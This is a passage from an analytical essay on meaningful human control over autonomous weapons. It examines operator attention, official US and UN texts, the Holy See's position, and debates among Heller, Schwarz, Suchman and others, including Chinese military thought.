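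An operator can be conscious in nearly every sense and still be of no use in the loop if he isn't paying attention to the target. He then isn't using the understanding he has, so he doesn't catch errors or judge whether an attack is lawful. If he has a reason for clicking, it is to clear the queue, and a guard who dies because of that click has received hardly more consideration than one whom a drone selected.

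Habit isn't always a fault, however. Semler mentions that people drive without being aware of every press of the brake, and most of them do it safely. A good driver's habit responds to what is on the road, so she brakes for a child before she has had time to think. An experienced operator may be able to recognise a doubtful target in the same way. To find out whether his habit is a skill, the army could occasionally put a plainly marked school in his queue, with no real missile depending on his answer, and see whether he stops at it.

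His inattention doesn't free him from blame either. He let the work become automatic, and he could have asked for a break. His superiors deserve more of the blame if they gave him the long shift and punished people who fell behind. In either case, somebody was attentive earlier, when they agreed to the shift or drew it up, and they have to answer for that decision.

### The commander who is asleep

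In the opposite case, a commander does all her thinking in advance. At ten in the evening she authorises a drone to attack armed men at the ammunition store between two and four in the morning. She has studied the place, knows what the drone tends to get wrong, and has ruled out everywhere civilians might be. She then goes to bed, and when the drone kills the guard at three o'clock, she is asleep and therefore unconscious in the ordinary sense.

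Only the argument from preventing error clearly counts against her being asleep. If a farmer walks into the area at five to three, she can't call off the attack, though the officer on night duty may be able to. The other arguments depend on her state of mind at ten o'clock, when she made the legal judgement and accepted responsibility. That judgement had to cover every change she could foresee. Sleep doesn't cancel her responsibility, just as a man who sets a trap in his garden is to blame for what it does at night.

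Her reasons also persist while she is asleep. She still intends to protect her troops, just as she still has her beliefs. If the drone kills the guard because he is an armed man defending the shells, it does so for her reasons, at least if finding him did not itself require moral judgement. Whether the dignity argument rules out the attack depends on whether it requires a decision about each person. Peter Asaro, who does require one, would object, but he would object just as much if she were awake and the drone attacked without asking her.

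The sleeping commander satisfies more of the justifications for human involvement than the operator who was awake all day. These justifications therefore depend much more on when people use their attention and understanding than on whether anyone is conscious at the moment of death. The phrase "in the loop" suggests the opposite, since the strict definition puts only the operator in the loop.

### What the official texts assume

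The American directive contains nothing about consciousness, and it doesn't explain what makes a judgement human beyond the fact that a human makes it. It refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but these cover matters like reliable systems and careful personnel. Officials could apply the whole directive without agreeing on whether machines can think. The zombie and the sleeping commander would meet its standard of human judgement. The conscious drone would count as an autonomous weapon like any other because it isn't human.

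The UN experts' text has no theory of the mind either. Its requirements for people are practical, such as anticipating a weapon's effects, limiting the area where it is used and being able to switch it off. The verb "anticipate" implies some understanding, and a chain of command implies people who can answer for their orders, but neither implies anything about conscious experience. Even the most general appeals leave the matter open. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that after the November conference the Red Cross repeated that the rule should be that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", but the quoted statement doesn't specify what machines lack.

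The experts also removed a reference to "ethical considerations" from their text. The phrase was too vague to require much, so removing it probably changes few practical duties, but a state that opposes autonomous weapons because of dignity, or because machines do not act for reasons, can no longer cite it. The remaining text is mostly about complying with the law, which suits the arguments from error and legal judgement. If a machine one day obeyed the law more reliably than people do, a text based on compliance alone would offer less reason to keep a person involved.

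Leaving out the philosophy may have made agreement easier, since states that disagree about what a person is can still agree on a time limit for a drone. The removal therefore doesn't show that the experts rejected ethics. Ethics also has a place in the CCW, the treaty to which a new protocol would belong. Its preamble refers to "the dictates of the public conscience", a formula that goes back to 1899. Conscience here means people's shared sense of right and wrong, not consciousness, although French uses one word for both.

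### The Holy See and the human person

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, does base its position in the Geneva talks on a view of what people are. It told the expert group in 2024 that states must preserve human control over the choices AI programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it". Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its representative in Geneva, argued that the human person is "endowed with reason" and has a capacity for moral judgement that no algorithms can replicate, "no matter how complex", as WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons at United Nations* reports. The Holy See concludes from this that autonomous weapons can't be morally responsible.

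The Holy See had said much the same in 2021, when its ambassador said that nobody could replace this human capacity or program it into a machine, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. These are separate claims, because a trained network might show good judgement that nobody had programmed into it, as critics of the argument from codification point out. The Holy See would have to answer that such a network was only imitating something that belongs to persons.

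*Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, explains why the Church thinks so. It treats human intelligence as an activity of the whole person, body and soul, who seeks the truth, lives among other people and is open to God. It regards AI, which performs particular tasks, as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it. It considers humans, but not AI, to be moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences.

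The note bases a person's dignity on being human rather than on having experiences. It says that a person's worth doesn't depend on what he can do, and it gives an unborn child and an unconscious person as examples. A guard asleep at his post would therefore have the same dignity as one who was awake or permanently unconscious. For the person who decides, the note emphasises reason and freedom, which it attributes to a being with a soul. A machine that could feel pain would presumably still not qualify to make the decision. The zombie commander may not make sense on this view. The note draws on the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, which takes the soul to be what makes a human body alive, so a living human commander would have one.

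The Holy See's position gives the clearest reason in this debate why a human being, and not just any competent agent, has to make the decision. It is also the hardest position to defend to someone who doesn't share the Church's view of the soul. Such a person might accept that today's machines have no moral judgement but still ask how anyone can know that no possible machine could have it.

Pope Leo XIV's practical demands about military AI don't depend on whether humans have a soul. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that he called that year for clear responsibility "at every stage", from the people who design these systems to those who rely on them for decisions. An atheist lawyer could ask for the same thing. The article also mentions a 2023 interfaith statement against killer robots, which Buddhist groups joined alongside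 Christian and Muslim ones, even though most Buddhist traditions deny that a person has a permanent soul.

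## The picture of the human being behind the doctrine, and its critics

The American directive and the UN draft don't need a theory of what people are, but many arguments for keeping people in control rely on a particular picture of the human being. This person takes in the facts, thinks them over calmly and can feel pity for whoever is in his sights. He is also separate from the machine, so he can judge its proposals as an outsider. He needs calm deliberation to catch many errors and weigh civilian lives properly, and he needs pity to show mercy. He could hardly act as a check on the weapon if he were just another component of it.

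### Heller on real soldiers

Human Rights Watch has argued that a soldier who meets a frightened mother and her children playing with toy guns would understand what was happening, while a machine might attack. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes the example more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around them. They may die unless the soldier sees that the mother is afraid rather than angry, realises that the boys are playing, concludes that they aren't taking part in the fighting, and lowers his weapon before he fires by reflex.

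Heller claims that critics compare machines with a soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably acts on his decisions. He believes that no such soldier exists and that real soldiers perform worst in the conditions combat creates.

Much of his evidence about reasoning comes from psychology experiments. American military cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. Patriot missile operators judged the same information about an aircraft differently depending on the order in which it arrived. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants, though that figure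 alone doesn't show how many rested cadets would have obeyed.

Heller also cites real attacks. In 2015 American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that they had mistaken for a Taliban base. The building had the same kind of arch as a real base nearby, which seemed to confirm their belief, although such arches are common in the region. In 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in a car, including seven children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of that make in that place, and the operators discounted signs that they had the wrong car. The operators were in no physical danger, so fear for their own lives can't explain the mistake. The case therefore counts against the view that distance and time are enough to produce good judgement.

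Heller argues that anger and stress do far more harm in combat than compassion prevents. He also doubts that most soldiers trying to survive a firefight think about what it means to take a life. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may have more time to think about it, and may be just as troubled afterwards.

Heller gives mercy little weight. The law of war doesn't require a soldier to feel compassion, and mercy can have bad results, as when a spared enemy kills somebody the next day. He thinks refusing to kill lawfully is more likely to make war less humane than more. To establish that, someone would have to track what spared soldiers went on to do, and nobody seems to have done so.

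Heller would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that a state should have to show that a weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the kind of combat where the state means to use it. He expects some weapons to meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but he thinks it may take decades in close urban fighting, or never happen.

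### Whether the critics idealise soldiers

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic say that no criticism they know of depends on soldiers being good. They think it matters that a machine can't understand a violent death, even if soldiers who can understand it often behave badly. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law review article, takes no position on whether machines can outperform people, because its argument is meant to apply either way. Heller therefore goes too far when he says that critiques based on machines' lack of humanity all assume an ideal soldier. He is right, though, about critics who predict that soldiers will make fewer mistakes than machines, because that prediction has to be about the soldiers armies actually have.

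Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller idealises the machines. To show that software could tell real guns from toys, he relied on a scanner whose maker claimed nearly 95% certainty. The figure came from a promotional video, and the company had designed the scanner to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels.

Even a true figure of 95% could be much less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a scanner is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people in a crowd of 1,000, ten of whom are armed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about fifty of the others, so more than four in five of those it flags will be unarmed. Someone who overlooked this would be ignoring how common something is, which is one of the human failings Heller himself lists.

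Heller accepts that states shouldn't rely on companies' claims, but he points out that his argument only requires machines to do better than soldiers, not to be perfect. He also thinks machines are easier to prepare for war, because an army can run them through far more practice situations and can't give recruits a realistic fear of death in training. That is a real advantage, but a machine's training can't include tactics the enemy has not yet invented.

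The two sides also disagree about what the law requires of a soldier. Heller thinks the law of war mostly has a "machine logic" of simple distinctions based on visible behaviour, and that this is why frightened people can follow it at all. For instance, a soldier who wants to surrender hasn't surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. But states disagree about what a white flag means, and proportionality isn't a matter of visible behaviour. Heller concedes that proportionality may be difficult for machines, but says it is often difficult for people too.

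Other writers reject the idea that war would be better without emotion. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, calls emotions "indispensable" for moral reasoning and self-control. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) disputes the belief that machines would prevent atrocities because they can't feel hatred or panic. That belief is much more plausible for a killing at a checkpoint than for a planned massacre, which officials may organise calmly and according to official procedure. A government that wanted a massacre would also find obedient machines more useful than soldiers, some of whom might refuse. Heller's comparison works best when the people giving the orders want to obey the law.

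Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that research should treat people and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) as competitors. Armed forces mostly combine the two, and people's prejudices enter the software when they label the data and decide what marks someone as a fighter. One such sign, she reports, is regularly changing phone numbers. Such software may avoid a tired recruit's mistakes, but a mistaken assumption about phone numbers could affect thousands of people. Bo adds that there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, so there is no reliable human record to compare a machine with.

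Heller agrees that researchers should study people and machines together. He concludes that people should be in the loop only when we can't trust the weapons. This rule is too simple for the usual case, in which the software is fairly good but a reviewer would still catch some of its mistakes.

### Schwarz on judgement inside the system

Schwarz agrees with Heller that putting a person on the loop does not solve the problem, but she sees this as an argument against the weapons. She develops the point in an earlier article, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She thinks AI that helps to choose targets also shapes what its users notice and which options they consider, so the ordinary view of technology as a neutral tool does not fit it. On that view, a soldier decides what to do with a rifle, and the rifle adds no aims of its own.

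One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that was meant to find and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software shows the crew a list of "objects of interest", and a person chooses from it. An army engineer compared it to having an extra soldier in the tank, but an extra soldier doesn't usually decide what everyone else looks at. The crew could still search the rest of the scene, but they would lose the speed the army wanted.

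Schwarz borrows the term "cognitive assemblage" from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who uses it for networks in which people and devices affect each other's thinking. Digital assistants are a familiar example. A driver who always follows her phone's directions may never learn the streets, so she comes to depend on the phone.

This goes further than automation bias, because Schwarz worries that the user may stop asking certain questions at all. Suppose an analyst's screen has boxes for the type of building, the software's confidence and the expected number of deaths, but none for anything odd in the picture, such as washing on a line. In his first week he mentions the washing to a colleague. A year later he may not notice it, because it has never affected what he enters.

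If Schwarz is right, the doctrine asks people to protect their judgement by using it on a system that gradually wears it away. More training may not help if it teaches them to think in the system's terms. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom she quotes, had a similar fear in the 1950s, writing that if an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood. Kalpouzos feared the same for people applying the law of war.

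It is uncertain how far this happens to military operators. The evidence on people who work with AI or autopilots concerns their habits and skills, but Schwarz's claim also covers what people notice as morally important. The best evidence would come from following the same officers for years as they worked with targeting software, and there seems to be very little public research of that kind.

A sceptic could also object that every tool shapes the people who use it. A map reduces a village to a few black squares, and drill teaches a recruit to fire before thinking much. Tools and training have always shaped soldiers' judgement, so the fact that software does too isn't enough to condemn it. Software might even improve that judgement, for example by alerting an analyst to a family he had missed.

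Schwarz would probably answer that armies build these systems to be faster and more lethal, so the changes are unlikely to encourage hesitation. This is plausible, but it means the harm depends partly on what armies ask for. They could order a system that limits the number of targets per hour, or one that makes the analyst describe a scene before showing him a label. Schwarz would still doubt that such systems provided adequate moral control, but her argument supports rules about speed and screen design as well as opposition to autonomous weapons.

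### Suchman and the line between people and machines

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubts that people and machines are separate enough to compare in the way Heller does. In the 1980s, at a Xerox research centre in California, she studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect only a few things, such as a button being pressed or a cover being opened. It couldn't hear the users telling each other that they were confused, so it sometimes gave instructions for a different stage of the job from the one they thought they were at.

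Lucy Suchman concluded in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that what people do depends on their circumstances in ways that no plan fully specifies. She later applied similar reasoning to weapons. A soldier at a roadblock can use anything around him to work out what a driver is doing, such as the driver's hesitation or a passenger's joke. A weapon can use only what its sensors register and what its designers prepared it to recognise.

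Suchman rejects the idea of an independent human judge, even though this argument sounds like a defence of it. She and Jutta Weber argued in 2016 that the ability to act comes from people and machines in combination, not from either alone. A sniper's judgement depends on her scope, her radio and whoever assigned her position. A drone that chooses targets "by itself" depends on the people who labelled its training pictures and the mechanic who charged its battery. Suchman still opposes autonomous weapons, because some combinations leave nobody able to judge the situation or answer for what happens.

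Writers who reject the picture of a self-contained, rational human being set above everything else often call themselves posthumanists. Feminist legal scholars among them add that this picture never included everyone, since philosophers and lawyers long took an educated man as their model and treated women and colonised peoples as less rational. One of them, Emily Jones, argued in 2018 that the focus on fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the life-and-death decisions that people and machines already share.

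If officers reviewing targets from Israel's Lavender system mainly checked that each one was a man, requiring their approval did nothing to correct the assumption that being male makes someone a likely fighter.

Posthumanist writers have been better at criticising the present rules than at drafting new ones. The most usable suggestions come from lawyers like Bo, who doesn't reject the individual but wants the law to consider the whole system of people and software. She describes control as spread over many points in a weapon's life, including the programmers' work. She also notes that an army could turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon by removing the human step. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons would not apply to decision-support systems, despite how much the two have in common.

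Applied to the analyst with fifteen seconds, such rules might require:

- a record of who chose the signs that the software treats as evidence, and why;
- tests of the analyst and the software working together, at the speed the army intends to use;
- a limit on how many targets he may approve in an hour;
- a named officer with the power to stop the whole process, as well as one strike.

These are much closer to the measures in the UN draft than you might expect from the theory behind them. They also carry the risk that everyone involved will blame the system. To prevent this, Bo wants to keep criminal responsibility but rethink it to account for errors that people and software produce together.

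Some posthumanists also face the question of why people should have the final say at all if no sharp line separates people from machines. They can answer that the two still differ. Even if a soldier couldn't have fired the missile alone, he can suffer, explain himself and go to prison, and today's drones can't.

### Whether the picture is Western

The calm individual who judges for himself looks a good deal like a figure from European philosophy, one Kant would have recognised. The demand for human control isn't only Western, however. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights stated that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. Christof Heyns, who was South African, later presented the dignity argument as "an African perspective" and wrote that "death by algorithm" challenges assumptions in the world's ethical, legal and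 religious systems (Heyns 2017). Confirming such a broad claim would take much more than one article. People who demand human control can also hold different pictures of the human being. One person may want a human decision because she believes in individual conscience, and another because he thinks someone must answer to a community for a killing.

China's armed forces have their own tradition of writing about people and weapons. In his 1938 lectures *On Protracted War*, Mao Zedong rejected the theory that weapons decide everything and said that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". Japan had invaded with much better weapons, and many Chinese people doubted that they could win. Mao was telling them that a determined population could defeat a better-equipped army. He also held that the ability to act consciously on ideas distinguishes people from all other beings.

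Mao separated people from things as sharply as Kant did, but by people he meant a mobilised nation, which he considered decisive because it could win. His claim does not require an officer to think about whether a particular guard should die. It also owes a good deal to Marx, who was German, which is one reason not to treat "Western" and "Chinese" thought as entirely separate.

Chinese strategists now write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes central to fighting. The American analyst Elsa Kania described this literature in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some of the military writers she read expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing commanders to hand many decisions to machines. Someone who believes this can still agree with Mao that people decide wars, on the view that they do so beforehand, when they plan the war and design the software. The idea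 isn't uniquely Chinese, since the U.S. Air Force's 2009 plan and the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine have much in common with it.

Another reason for keeping people in charge is political authority. In June 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had built an AI commander that could run simulated battles without human help. According to the newspaper, they confined it to the laboratory because of the principle that the Communist Party commands the gun. If that is the real reason, the objection to an AI general is that it would take authority away from the Party, not that it lacks compassion. A democracy could similarly object that voters never chose the machine.

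Official papers are a poor guide to what Chinese or American officers believe. Bächle and Bareis, who compared the two countries' papers on military AI in 2022, argue that governments define "autonomous weapons" to suit their national interests. China described the weapons it would ban narrowly in the UN talks that year, which fits their argument well. A government that promises human control may be sincere, but it may also be using the promise to criticise a rival's weapons while protecting its own.

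The evidence on the Chinese side is also thin in other ways. Readers outside China know much of this writing through a few translators and analysts, who naturally choose the striking passages. The writers are often military academics working under censorship, and an article about future war doesn't show what a Chinese officer would do with a doubtful target, or how Chinese people in general think about persons. Confucian ethics, for example, emphasizes relationships and the duties that come with a position. A Confucian might care less about the commander's inner deliberation than about what she owes to her soldiers and the people of the town. That would be a real alternative to the picture of the solitary judge, but there is little sign of it in the Chinese military writing available in English.
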